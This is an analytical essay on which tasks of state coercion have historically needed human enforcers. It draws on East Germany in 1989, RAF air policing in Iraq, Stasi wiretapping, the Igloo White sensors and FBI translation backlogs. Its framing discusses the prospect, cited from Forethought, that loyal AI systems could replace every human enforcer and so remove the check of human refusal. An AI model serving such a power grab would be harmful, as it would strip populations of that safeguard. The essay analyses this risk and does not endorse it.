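# Which tasks of coercion have stayed human, and whether AI can take them over

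## What tasks does coercing a population involve?

Coercion is making people obey by force or the threat of force. Every state coerces people to some extent, because tax offices, courts and traffic police all depend ultimately on someone's power to take property or lock a person up. Authoritarian governments use the same means against their opponents. An enforcer is anyone whose work coercion depends on, including soldiers, police officers, prison guards, analysts who read reports and the informants who supply them.

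Enforcers cost money, and rulers have to be able to trust them. Governments have therefore repeatedly bought technology that lets fewer enforcers control more people, such as machine guns, bombers, wiretaps, sensors and drones. Each took over some tasks but left others that only people could do, chiefly interpreting intelligence, knowing the local area, judging who is a target, arresting people and running prisons. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) and robots can take over these remaining tasks depends on what they involve.

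### The chain of tasks

Suppose a government has banned a trade union and wants to shut down the union's branch in a town of 40,000 people, but does not know who the members are.

First, someone has to gather information. An informant sits in on meetings, the telephone company hands over call records, and a camera films the street outside the hall. Most of the information is about people who have nothing to do with the union.

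An analyst then has to interpret the calls. Three hundred people might telephone the branch secretary in a month, nearly all of them relatives, customers or a dentist's office. If one caller says that the wedding is on Friday, the analyst has to judge whether the caller means a wedding or is using a code for a strike.

The analyst often needs local knowledge, which means knowing who people are, whom they are tied to and what their acts mean in a particular place. Little of this is in any file. A constable who grew up in the town knows that the men who meet behind the bakery are playing cards, and that two cousins share the name on the membership list but only one of them has ever cared about politics.

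The next task is target judgement, which means deciding whether a particular person or place should be attacked or seized, given the aims and the harm a mistake would do. For example, an official may have to choose between arresting a group's secretary tonight and watching for another month in the hope of finding its treasurer. Arresting the wrong person can turn a family that had no quarrel with the government against it.

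The arrest itself is physical work. Officers have to find the house, get through the door, recognise the right person, overcome any resistance and leave through a street full of neighbours. They usually have to do this without killing the suspect, whom the government wants to question.

The last task is custody, which means holding people against their will and keeping them alive and in order. Guards feed, count and search prisoners, keep enemies apart and call the doctor, day and night. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four full-time guards.

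Each of these steps is needed for the next. Police with a perfect list but no cells have to let everyone go, and without a good list they imprison the wrong people. Interrogating prisoners also provides information for the earlier steps. The government does not have to carry out every step against every resident, because most people stay away from a banned union if they expect the police to find and hold them. A government that visibly loses the ability to carry out one step therefore loses some of that threat.

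A government could skip most of this work by punishing the whole town. Such violence is indiscriminate, meaning it falls on a group whatever its members did. Selective violence targets individuals for what they did, which takes far more knowledge but gives residents a reason to stay out of the union. They have no such reason if they face the same punishment either way.

### Substitutes, complements and what is left over

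A residual task is one that still needs people after a technology has taken over others. Residual tasks can make up most of the work. A machine that records telephone calls, for example, is a substitute for the clerk who used to listen and take notes. It is a complement to the analyst, meaning that it makes the analyst's task more valuable, because someone must interpret the thousands of hours of talk it records. One device can thus replace some workers and create demand for others, so the total number of workers may fall or rise.

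A second distinction, for machines that move, is between remote operation, where a person steers the machine from a distance, and autonomy, where the machine chooses its own actions. If the police send a tracked robot into the secretary's house while an officer watches through its camera and works the controls, the officer is still making the arrest, but at less risk. If the robot finds its own way upstairs, recognises the secretary and decides how to restrain a struggling adult, it has taken over the officer's task. Many machines fall in between. They may, for example, navigate unaided but wait for a person's approval before using force. Remote operation can spare enforcers danger and travel without reducing their number.

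### Why it matters who does the work

Anyone who carries out one of these tasks can refuse, delay, warn the victim or desert. An analyst can leave a name out of a report, a constable can knock softly and write that nobody was home, an officer's sister can telephone the target an hour before a raid, and a guard can stop turning up for work. Open refusal is the rarest of these and the most dangerous for the person who does it; the ruler may never learn of the others. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes this as an existing check on governments, which are held accountable partly by officials and soldiers who refuse or "slow-roll" orders that are clearly unlawful or undemocratic.

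Almost five hundred years ago, a French student, Étienne de La Boétie, proposed that every government, however violent, depends on the tacit consent of its population, and that the population can withdraw it. In *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, Bleiker (1993) finds that the events of 1989 confirm part of this theory, but thinks it is too simple because it sorts everyone into oppressors and oppressed and leaves out the circumstances that let protest succeed.

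A narrower version concerns only enforcers. In *Nonviolent Revolutions*, Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared successful and failed uprisings in China, East Germany, Panama, Chile, Kenya and the Philippines. She concluded that defections from the security forces strongly influenced the outcome, and that governments that kept their troops' loyalty were the least likely to collapse. Six countries are a small sample, and soldiers may desert a government because they see it is already falling.

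### East Germany, October and November 1989

East Germany was a communist state ruled by a single party, the SED, and had a large secret police, the Stasi. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it to reach the West. Many who stayed began to march, especially in Leipzig on Monday evenings.

At first the enforcers followed orders. On 2 October 1989, up to 20,000 people marched in Leipzig, and police confronted them with helmets, shields, batons and dogs. *October 2, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, describes the force used as the most brutal the city had yet seen. Around 7 October, East Germany's fortieth anniversary, police and Stasi officers arrested about 1,200 demonstrators across the country.

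The government also called out its workplace militia, some 200,000 people, mostly party members, who trained alongside their ordinary jobs. The Stasi's report of 23 October on the militia's strength and readiness, Stasi-Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Kampfkraft und Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen der Arbeiterklasse*, leaves out four districts. Commanders had alerted 8,162 members and sent 2,272 of them directly against protesters. The Stasi counted 346 militia members who rejected the order to deploy, 336 who resigned from the militia and 149 who left the party, but judged that the majority had shown themselves ready to act.

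Those 346 were about 4 per cent of the members alerted, and they did not stop the deployments. But the figure probably understates how reluctant the militia was, because commanders expected refusals and had already changed what they asked for. In some districts they had used only hand-picked members, or had kept their units on patrol and in reserve. Earlier in the year the authorities had dropped a plan to train the militia for street fighting because so many members objected.

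The government wanted to end the Leipzig marches for good on Monday 9 October and, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig, openly threatened to use firearms. Some 8,000 police and other forces stood ready, and at least 70,000 people came. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* reports that the city's police chief suggested a retreat, nobody could reach the party leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone, and the acting party secretary in Leipzig revoked the order to take action on his own authority. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m. Another history, *9 October in Leipzig*, emphasises that Berlin gave no order to intervene. Both can be true if the order he revoked was a local one. In either version, the decision was made by mid-level officials who were not hearing from their superiors, rather than by policemen refusing an order to fire.

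A month later the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced new travel rules at a press conference and said by mistake that they applied at once. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall to try them. Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel in charge of passport control, was the senior Stasi officer on duty at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, where he had served for 25 years. *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Sarotte, 2018) reconstructs his night from interviews, Stasi documents and television footage. Jäger telephoned his superiors about 30 times and heard each time that nothing had changed. Their one concession was to let him send the loudest people out on condition that they never came back, and he obeyed. Hans-Hermann Hertle's *The Fall of the Berlin Wall* adds that the guards stamped these people's identity cards "invalid", which deprived them of their citizenship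 without their knowledge.

Some of those who went through were young parents who had wanted a quick look at the West and had left their children asleep at home. When they returned, guards told them they could not come in. Jäger had instructions to readmit nobody, but he let them in, which was his first act of disobedience. Shortly before 11.30 p.m., with tens of thousands of people in the surrounding streets, he rang his commanding officer and said, "I am going to end all controls and let the people out." The officer objected. Jäger ended the call, and two of his men began to open the main gate by hand.

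Jäger defied instructions about who might pass a gate. Neither Sarotte nor Hertle reports an order to shoot, though Jäger's men had pistols and there were machine guns at the crossing. The accounts differ on why he gave way. Sarotte stresses anger: he had overheard a superior ask whether he was a coward, and he believed that he was dying of cancer. In Hertle's telling, the guards had no new orders and feared for their lives. Jäger credits the crowd. "I didn't open the wall," he said in a report published by the San Francisco radio station KALW (2014). These motives are compatible, and any one of them was enough to stop him enforcing the border. But they are an unreliable safeguard. Sarotte notes that other Stasi officers were eager to start shooting, and thinks the night could have gone very differently with someone else on duty.

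The technology at the crossing also mattered, because Jäger's decision took effect through the people who operated the gate there. If headquarters could have locked it remotely, he would have had less to decide, and the remote operator would not have had to fear the crowd or face the parents. That operator could still have refused, but would have had fewer of the reasons that moved Jäger.

Other things besides refusal restrained the East German leadership. The state was close to bankruptcy, and Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* shows that its leading economists were counting on West German loans, which a violent crackdown would have put out of reach. The government still had its own army, and Hertle notes that elite units went on higher alert on 10 November but were not deployed. But it could no longer count on troops from outside. Soviet soldiers had put down the East German rising of June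 1953, but by 1989, as Bleiker explains, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had ended the policy of propping up allied governments by force. Reluctant enforcers check a ruler only while nobody and nothing else can do their work.

### Three questions and two views

Discussions of technology and coercion often conflate three questions that can have different answers: how many people coercion requires, whether it requires any, and whether the people still involved could stop the ruler.

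If new machines cut the number of enforcers in the town from 200 to 20, the number needed has changed greatly, but the answer to the second question is still yes. Whether those 20 could halt the government's campaign is a separate matter, which depends on whether they work at a step that everything else passes through, how quickly the government can replace them, and whether they can agree among themselves to stop. In East Germany, deployments went ahead although 346 militia members refused, while one lieutenant colonel opened a border crossing. Even ten thousand clerks might not halt a campaign if each sees only a fragment of a case, because they may never realise there is anything to refuse.

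The definition of an enforcer includes a technician who keeps the machines running, if the coercion would fail without that work. So a government that no longer needs soldiers may still need human enforcers to maintain its machines.

People who think about AI and coercion disagree mainly about whether AI can take over the tasks that have stayed human. One view is that AI, like earlier technologies, will take over some tasks and leave others to people. Rulers would then still need human enforcers, though perhaps fewer of them and for different work.

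One view is that advanced AI and robots together could do every task involved in coercing a population, so a ruler would need no human enforcers. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes this prospect as replacing human workers with AI systems loyal to a single person.

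## What did machine guns and aircraft leave for people to do?

The machine gun let a handful of soldiers do killing that had once taken hundreds. According to Longoria (1992), in *A Historical View of Air Policing Doctrine*, Hiram Maxim's gun of 1884 was the first automatic weapon powered solely by its own recoil. European armies soon used it in their colonial wars. The best-known victory won with it was at Omdurman, in Sudan, though the gun was only one of the causes.

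### Omdurman and the government of Sudan

On 2 September 1898, General Herbert Kitchener commanded about 8,000 British and 17,000 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers outside Omdurman. They faced roughly 50,000 men fighting for the Khalifa Abdullahi, ruler of the Islamic state that had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. By noon, some 10,000 of the Khalifa's men and about 50 of Kitchener's were dead. Kitchener's artillery, on land and on gunboats in the Nile, had opened fire at well over a mile, and his infantry had joined in with modern rifles while most of the attackers were still too far away to fire back. His Maxim machine guns added to the killing after it had begun.

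The Khalifa himself escaped, and British-led troops needed more than a year to find and kill him.

The victors now had about a million square miles to govern. Britain and Egypt nominally ruled Sudan together, but British officials held the senior posts. Their corps, the Sudan Political Service, seldom had many more than 150 members at a time, so most of the daily work of coercion fell to other people. Chiefs collected taxes, settled disputes and handed over wanted men. Egyptian and later Sudanese junior officials ran the district offices. Clerks, at first mostly Egyptians and Syrians, kept the files, and local men made up nearly all of the police and prison guards. Egyptian and Sudanese battalions and a small British garrison backed them up.

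These intermediaries had some power of their own. A British inspector who spoke poor Arabic and no southern languages could understand a witness only through an interpreter. He relied on a chief to tell him who had stolen cattle, and the chief might name a rival instead of the thief. Soldiers could also refuse to obey. In November 1924 Sudanese troops mutinied in Khartoum, and British troops had to fight them there.

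Machine guns made it easy to destroy an army that attacked in the open. They did not help anyone find out who owed tax, and guards armed with them still had to stay awake all night.

### From the punitive expedition to the bomber

Where a colonial government had almost no officials, it often punished tribes by sending in soldiers. When a tribe broke a treaty or took a hostage, a column marched to its villages, burned houses and crops, killed anyone who resisted, and went home. In *Air Control*, the military historian James Corum estimates that Britain mounted hundreds of these expeditions between 1840 and 1940, and probably thousands. Each one deterred the tribe for months or years, and then the army had to come back.

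Aircraft could do similar damage within hours. The Royal Air Force (RAF), formed in 1918, first tried this in British Somaliland, where the religious leader Muhammad 'Abdille Hassan had been fighting the British for twenty years. By Longoria's count, four land campaigns between 1900 and 1905 had cost more than £3 million and killed over 400 Britons without defeating him for good. In January 1920 aircraft bombed his forts for a few days. African and Indian troops then chased him across the country while the aircraft scouted for them. He escaped into Ethiopia and died there of influenza, but his movement collapsed, and the whole operation cost £80,000.

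The RAF's chief, Hugh Trenchard, badly needed a success of this kind because the army and navy wanted their aircraft back. He soon had the chance to offer the RAF's services in a much larger country.

### The plan for Iraq

Britain captured Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and then ruled it under a League of Nations mandate. In 1920 much of the country rebelled. According to Corum, the 60,200 troops already there could barely hold on, and Britain sent about 29,000 more. Britain spent £40 million suppressing the revolt and had 1,040 soldiers killed or missing. An estimated 8,450 Iraqis died.

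Winston Churchill, who had ridden in a cavalry charge at Omdurman, was colonial secretary by March 1921. At a conference in Cairo that month, he took up Trenchard's proposal for air policing, or air control, which meant controlling a territory mainly with aircraft and the threat of bombing. The plan allowed for eight squadrons, three companies of armoured cars and only four battalions of infantry, two British and two Indian. But Peter Gray's *The Myths of Air Control and the Realities of Imperial Policing* points out that nine battalions were present on the day the RAF took over in October 1922.

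A fuller list appears in Elmer Scovill's *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which draws on the British government's unpublished records. Besides the squadrons, there were four armoured-car companies, eight battalions of infantry and one of pioneers, who did the army's labouring and building. Britain also had 4,750 levies, mostly Kurds and Assyrians, and the new Iraqi army had 4,300 men. Some 9,000 locally recruited soldiers therefore supported the aircraft, in addition to the nine battalions. The garrison did not shrink to the planned four battalions until February 1924.

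According to figures Churchill later published, the garrison in Iraq cost Britain £20.1 million in 1921/2, £6.6 million in 1922/3 and £1.6 million in 1927/8. Aircraft explain only part of the fall. The largest drop, £13.5 million, came in 1922/3, and the RAF was in command for only the second half of that financial year. Some of the saving also came from passing costs to others. Corum notes that the government of India paid for the Indian battalions and that Iraq's own revenues supported local forces.

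### From summons to bombing

The first air commander in Iraq, John Salmond, described the official procedure for approving a bombing in a September 1923 letter to Trenchard, which Gray quotes. A British adviser in the district had to request it. The Iraqi interior minister, another British adviser and the High Commissioner (Britain's chief representative in Baghdad) then considered the request. Salmond could still object that an attack would not work, and he wrote that he had done so more than once. At least five people had a say in choosing the target before an aircraft took off. Salmond was writing to his own chief and had reason to make the process sound careful, but the division of labour he describes is plausible, since a pilot could not have known which sheikh had defied whom.

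A summons usually came before any bombing. In one early case, the Iraqi government called 42 sheikhs to a conference at Samawah, and only one came. A warning with a deadline followed, which aircraft could drop as leaflets. John Glubb, an intelligence officer, later told Scovill that he doubted the leaflets did much good, because hardly any of the tribesmen could read. He thought they mattered mainly to headquarters. Somebody often had to explain the threat in person.

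Scovill follows one case, using the RAF command's own report. In the autumn of 1924 Sheikh Salim al-Khayun, who lived in marshes in the south, was inciting his people to disobey the government. Some of the tribesmen defied a police party that approached their fort, and the police, who were too few to insist, left. On 24 November the authorities gave Salim five days to submit. On the 29th, the RAF warned the neighbouring village from the air that his house would be bombed the next day. The village had committed no offence. Aircraft bombed the house and his guest-house on three successive days, destroying the house. Salim surrendered unconditionally on 5 December. The report claims that no villager was harmed.

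The aircraft had succeeded where the police party had failed, but they had not caught Salim. They had made him decide to come in.

This was also the theory. Salmond wrote that killing was meant to be secondary and that air attacks worked mainly by interrupting daily life. Aircraft could keep people away from their homes, stop them ploughing or harvesting, burn their winter fuel and scatter their animals, and keep doing so for as long as the government liked. After a surrender, the RAF flew in troops or police and medical staff to stop looting, treat the injured and hand out food.

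The early doctrine had been much harsher. In 1921 one RAF officer recommended choosing the least accessible village of the most prominent tribe and attacking its houses, inhabitants, crops and cattle by day and night. According to a draft of the RAF's notes on Iraq, four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people. Corum attributes the milder later drafts to criticism in Parliament. He also found that the RAF gave the promised warnings inconsistently, particularly on the north-west frontier of India, where officers often preferred surprise.

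### The special service officers

Because aircraft could reach a disturbance within hours, the RAF needed to hear about it just as quickly and know who was behind it. It therefore posted intelligence officers, called special service officers, to live in the districts. Richard Newton, in *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons*, thinks most accounts of air control have missed their importance. Ralph Cochrane, an RAF officer of the time, wrote in 1931 that the essence of air control was "an accurate and detailed knowledge of the people".

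Few airmen wanted the job. They had joined to fly, and the posting meant years of hard, lonely living. The RAF offered extra marks in the staff college exam, chances to fly from nearby bases, and an allowance for a horse, a groom and an interpreter. It still had to recruit soldiers, and found it quicker to teach a soldier about aircraft than to teach an airman the language and how to live on the frontier. One recruit, H. P. W. Hutson, was the only Englishman in Fallujah. He took the post partly because the RAF would pay him an extra £20 a month for learning Arabic.

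The officers gathered most of their intelligence by visiting people. They stayed for days in tribal camps, listened to conversations, and noted which families were related and which were feuding. Hutson made friends with sheikhs and especially with the younger men. Aircraft carried officers to camps that had been almost out of reach. The officers also drew maps and lists of targets, because a crew ordered to destroy a particular sheikh's house needed someone to identify it.

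One of Glubb's first assignments shows how much this work could change how a report was understood. A group of settlements between Baghdad and Basra had not paid their taxes, and Glubb had to tell them to pay or be bombed. The British official responsible for the area thought it too dangerous to leave town, and the sheikhs would not go into town because they feared prison. Glubb rode out, and the leading sheikh received him as a guest.

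After two days of talk, Glubb understood the problem. Farmers upstream had taken all the water, so the villagers' crops had died and they had nothing to sell. Glubb told his hosts that he had really come to map their villages and choose targets. He advised them to report to the official, but they refused. The next day he guided aircraft to the villages, which bombed the sheikhs' houses and scattered the flocks. The sheikhs then came into town, where Glubb had arranged for the interior minister to meet them, and the two sides agreed to regulate the water so that the villages could pay.

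This account comes from an interview Glubb gave more than fifty years later. If it is right, the bombing brought the sheikhs to a meeting, and everything else depended on an officer who could ask why they had not paid. A pilot could not tell from the air whether a village was unable to pay or refusing to. By his account, Glubb already knew about the water before the first bomb fell, so understanding the problem did not prevent the violence.

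Officers were useful because they knew the tribes well, but that knowledge also gave them reasons to disagree with their orders, and they sometimes took the tribes' side. Newton found reports of officers interceding with the government on a tribe's behalf. Some stayed for more than ten years, gave up promotion and gained a reputation for having "gone native". Trenchard complained in 1927 that it was utterly wrong to have officers in Iraq who were not thoroughly loyal to the opinions of their head offices.

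The RAF also had far too few aircraft to cover the desert. In March 1924 a large force of raiders from Nejd, in what is now Saudi Arabia, crossed the border, killed several hundred Iraqi shepherds and drove off thousands of their sheep. RAF patrols missed the raiders, and the government learned of the attack several days later, when survivors reached the Euphrates. The raids stopped for about two years after a treaty in 1925. Scovill writes that when they began again, the RAF had replaced most of the people who knew the area.

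### Attacking the wrong people

A crew with poor information could easily attack the wrong tribe. Interwar pilots had little training in navigation, and one valley looked much like the next in the hills of Kurdistan or on India's frontier. Corum remarks that groups of tribesmen also looked alike from 7,000 feet. He concludes that crews sometimes attacked friendly villages by mistake but cannot say how often, because the victims had no way to complain to Parliament and the RAF was unlikely to publicize its errors. Crews in the 1920s worked from a map, a description and their own eyesight, while modern drones have much better cameras and large staffs to interpret the pictures.

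Aircrews who found the right village could still miss it with their bombs. In November 1928, RAF crews dropped 182 bombs on tribesmen on India's frontier, and 102 missed the villages altogether. Many of the aircraft had no bombsights. The RAF's headquarters staff nevertheless cited that month's operations as proof that crews could pick out the houses of individual leaders.

Pilots also made some of the judgements about targets. An RAF flight commander on the same frontier in the 1930s recalled that, after a warning, his crews could bomb any "assembly", which normally meant ten people. He remembered once finding nine, saying "That's within ten per cent and that's good enough," and blowing them up.

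Even with better aim, an aircraft could not have arrested anyone. Its crew could not land, pick out a tribe's murderers and take them to a cell. They could only hurt the tribe until somebody handed the culprits over. Longoria describes a case from the British protectorate of Aden in 1934. The British were paying sixteen men of the Quteibi tribe to guard part of a trade route, and three of them robbed a caravan and killed a man. The authorities ordered their arrest, but the tribe would not give them up. After two warnings most of the people left their homes, and the RAF bombed for eight days. Leaflets then advised them against returning at night. Officers called this an "inverted blockade", because it kept people out of their own villages.

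So the RAF had left the arrest to the tribe and was punishing everyone in it for failing to make one. Army commanders and officials in India objected that indiscriminate punishment would increase hatred of the British. The crews did apparently spare Salim's neighbours, as the RAF's defenders could point out, because he was a prominent man with a large house that stood apart in a known place. They had no comparable target when a murderer lived in a tent.

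### Who did the work?

The RAF claimed great success in Iraq. Longoria reports from its records that, with one exception, it never had to act twice against the same opponent between October 1922 and April 1924. The RAF also denied that tribesmen were getting used to bombing and insisted that familiarity made them fear it more.

The exception was Sheikh Mahmud, the most important Kurdish rebel of the period. Britain had interned him in India after an earlier revolt, then let him come home because he promised to cooperate and had more influence over other Kurds than any official did. He broke the promise. The RAF bombed his capital, Sulaimaniya, for several months without noticeable effect on him or his supporters. In May 1923 a column of troops marched in and he fled to Persia, but he came back after they left a few weeks later. In his last campaign, in 1930 and 1931, two mounted columns of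 the Iraqi army hunted him, and aircraft attacked only after the soldiers had found his men and pinned them down. This time the British banned the bombing of villages because they expected such bombing to win him supporters. When he surrendered, they flew him to a prison south of Baghdad.

Corum bases his criticism on campaigns like these, arguing that aircraft alone could deal only with cattle thieves, small raids and unpaid taxes, and that even then the effect wore off within a year or so. Ground troops took part in suppressing every serious rebellion in Iraq. Early RAF officers openly acknowledged this, and Salmond gave the army full credit in his account of Kurdistan. But the RAF made bolder claims as its position became more secure. By 1929 Trenchard was proposing to replace six battalions in East Africa with aircraft. Accounts from the 1930s played down the soldiers' role, and a history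 published in 1945 left the army out of the colonial campaigns entirely.

In Corum's view, later writers have repeated the omission. The political scientist Robert Pape cited the Turkish withdrawal from Iraq's northern border in 1924 as successful coercion from the air. Corum replies that six battalions of infantry had deployed north of Mosul at the same time. Newton (2019) also observes in *The RAF and Tribal Control* that modern analysts tend to treat British air control as the model for how technology might solve small wars.

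Gray, a senior RAF officer when he wrote, defends the service on different grounds from those its publicists used. He says the argument in the 1920s was really about who should command, and that the RAF wanted to lead a combined force because its survival as a separate service depended on it. On that reading, sensible airmen never claimed that aircraft could do without soldiers, so showing that soldiers took part doesn't refute them. Writing again in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review* (2011), he says the operations in Iraq needed ground forces, and especially political officers who knew local conditions. He also thinks critics single out bombing unfairly. Artillery often did more damage to villages, and Salmond maintained that both sides lost fewer people under air control than in the old expeditions. That comparison is hard to check because, as Corum found, the RAF learned to report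 the casualties it caused in vague terms.

Aircraft did take over some work completely. In April 1926 about 2,000 raiders from Syria attacked a tribe in northern Iraq that had only a few armoured cars to help it. Aircraft from Mosul arrived the same afternoon, killed more than fifty of the raiders and drove the rest back over the border. Infantry could not have arrived in time. The raiders were easy to identify from the air because they were armed, in open country and in the middle of an attack.

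Gray and Corum disagree about how much credit the aircraft deserve, but both accept that people on the ground were essential. The clearest evidence is Palestine, which Britain also held under a mandate. By the late 1920s its garrison consisted of aircraft, armoured cars and police, and it could not control the riots that broke out in the towns. During the Arab revolt of 1936 to 1939, the RAF's commander in Palestine, Arthur Harris, proposed dropping a large bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused, sent in thousands of soldiers, and used the aircraft to watch over road convoys.

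## What did wiretaps, sensors and drones leave for people to do?

Machine guns and bombers helped governments kill and destroy, while wiretaps, sensors and drones helped them see and hear, often in places where they had no informant or patrol. But a recording of a telephone call is of little use until someone works out what the callers meant, and these machines could produce recordings faster than people could go through them.

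### The Stasi's listeners

By 1988 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informants for 1989, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000, and puts the country's population at 16 million. Roughly one resident in 57 worked for the Stasi, openly or secretly.

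Only about a thousand of the full-time staff belonged to Department 26, which tapped telephones and hid microphones. Schmole reconstructs its work from the department's own records in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*. Over 400 of the staff worked in Berlin and about 600 in the districts, and most were technicians. They relied on informants inside the post office, which ran the telephone network. The engineers who dismantled the system after 1989 thought there had been more than a thousand of these informants.

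Hiding a microphone took several people. On 1 April 1983, five Stasi officers went to a private flat in East Berlin to prepare it for bugging. Two of them later reported that while a man from Department 26 was showing them how to work the equipment, his two colleagues took a video game, a calendar and probably the bathroom scales for themselves. According to Stasi-Mediathek, officers in other cases recruited a neighbour and drilled through the wall. Residents could mask their conversations by turning on a radio or a tap. The Stasi had permanent microphones in places it controlled, such as certain hotel rooms and the interrogation rooms of its remand prisons.

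Telephones were easier to tap, but someone still had to listen. In the early 1960s staff wore headphones and wrote down conversations by hand. Later, recorders switched themselves on when a caller lifted the receiver, so staff no longer had to wait for calls. They still had to listen to the tapes, often several times, to separate useful information from talk about family problems. Because tape was scarce, they typed up what they wanted and recorded over the rest.

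On a single day in October 1978, according to Schmole, one section monitored fourteen lines between East and West Berlin. It recorded 783 calls and found 33 pieces of information it considered important, along with 92 reports of people's moods and opinions. The calls revealed one planned escape to the West and four applications to emigrate that the Stasi regarded as illegal. The staff produced 189 transcripts.

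Equipment introduced in 1986 could record up to five telephone users at once and run unattended for two hours. By the end of the decade the Stasi could tap nearly 20,000 lines in East Berlin at the same time. Its Leipzig office listened in on 177,702 calls in 1985 and 248,325 in the first nine months of 1989, or more than 900 a day. It transcribed 14,945 of the 1989 calls, about 6 per cent. In Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, the office tapped 444,000 calls in the same nine months and transcribed just over 2 per cent.

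The staff may have listened to many more calls and found nothing worth typing, so these percentages do not measure how many calls they neglected. But the department did run short of people. Stasi-Mediathek reports that by the early 1980s it could no longer keep up with its surveillance orders inside East Germany, and in 1983 the Stasi gave the department's work against the West to another one.

The Leipzig figures end nine days before the huge march of 9 October 1989. The Stasi had listened to the opposition for years and had a library of some 2,000 voices to help it identify speakers, but knowing who the organisers were did not help it much against a crowd of that size.

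### Igloo White

The United States tried to automate more of the watching during the Vietnam War. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops to stop the trucks that used the Trail. From late 1967 the US Air Force monitored it with electronic sensors, in a programme called Igloo White. The aim was to cut an army's supplies rather than to coerce a population, but the difficulty of finding people who were hiding was the same.

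Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the network at some 20,000 sensors, most dropped from aircraft. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground like darts and registered vibrations. Their batteries lasted only weeks, so crews had to keep dropping more.

When a truck passed, the sensor sent out a weak radio signal. An aircraft circling overhead with a crew of 17 or 18 relayed it to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where about 400 people worked. Two of the most powerful computers then available sorted the signals and matched them to places on the Trail. An analyst decided whether the signals indicated a convoy worth attacking and, if so, alerted a flying command post, where a controller called in an air strike. Aircraft could sometimes reach the trucks in five minutes.

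The computers could calculate where a convoy was heading, but analysts had to work out whether the sensors had detected a convoy at all, because wind, thunder and frogs also set off the seismic ones. Nalty (2005) explains in *The War against Trucks*, an official air force history, that the acoustic sensors picked up noise from any direction and up to a kilometre away. An analyst who did not know the terrain and roads might not be able to tell where it came from. The sensors were also useful only on routes the Americans had already found. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the whole length of the Trail undetected.

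The North Vietnamese soon learned about the sensors. They said they could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived less steeply than a bomber. They then searched for the devices and destroyed or avoided them. They also drove animals along the paths to set off false alarms. Some sensors reacted to the chemicals in sweat and urine, so the North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees. Nalty thinks they may also have played recordings of trucks. These tricks cost almost nothing, and the analysts in Thailand could not check the signals in person.

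The Americans also tried to take people out of the relay aircraft. They fitted a small civilian plane with remote control, expecting a fleet of these planes to need only a quarter of the manpower. But the radio link could fail, so a pilot flew on every operational flight. One navigator remembered the typical pilot walking out to the plane with a blanket, a gallon of coffee and *War and Peace*. The remote control took about 46 people to operate and maintain, and in 1971 the air force removed it and continued to use pilots.

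Nobody could establish how many trucks all this had destroyed. The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. People were arguing over such claims before the network existed. A CIA memorandum, *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967*, discusses a prediction by the American ambassador to Laos that bombing could destroy every truck on the Trail by the end of that year.

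During the 1969–70 season, aircraft photographed stretches of road at dawn to look for wrecks. In the first six weeks they confirmed 7 of 103 reported truck kills. The crews might have given the wrong position, since the maps could be off by several thousand metres, or the North Vietnamese might have dragged the wrecks into the jungle before morning. The air force therefore did not reduce its totals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American officials generally discounted the totals by about 30 per cent, while the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency discounted them by 75 per cent. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force, later said that the claims had at times been double the number of trucks North Vietnam had.

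The air force historian Eduard Mark does defend the claims. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, and he thought this made them a reasonable basis for discussion, though not proven. Nalty is more doubtful about the imports as evidence, because North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971 while preparing a large offensive, for which it would have needed them anyway.

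Estimates of the supplies that got through varied just as much. The Seventh Air Force first reported that less than 12 per cent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 season had survived. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought that more than two-thirds had reached the battlefield over the whole campaign. The sensors could detect passing trucks, but someone would have had to be on the road to find out what the bombs had done to them.

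### The FBI's unheard recordings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had the same trouble as the Stasi's listeners, plus the problem of foreign languages. Its counterterrorism wiretaps recorded 193,819 hours of audio in languages such as Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto in the 2001 financial year, and 281,476 hours in 2003.

These figures come from a 2004 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program*. It describes the FBI's linguists as the first people to analyse a foreign-language call, because they had to decide whether to pass anything on to an agent. People who suspect they are being overheard talk in code or refer to things indirectly, so a linguist needed to know the culture as well as the language.

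The FBI roughly tripled its language budget, to nearly $70 million, and increased its linguists from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 in April 2004, but it still fell behind. Of the 1,675,268 hours it recorded for terrorism and espionage cases between October 2001 and December 2003, it had not reviewed 499,611, or 30 per cent. One person listening day and night would need 57 years to get through them. The unreviewed share was 20 per cent for the counterterrorism languages and 38 per cent for those used mainly in espionage cases.

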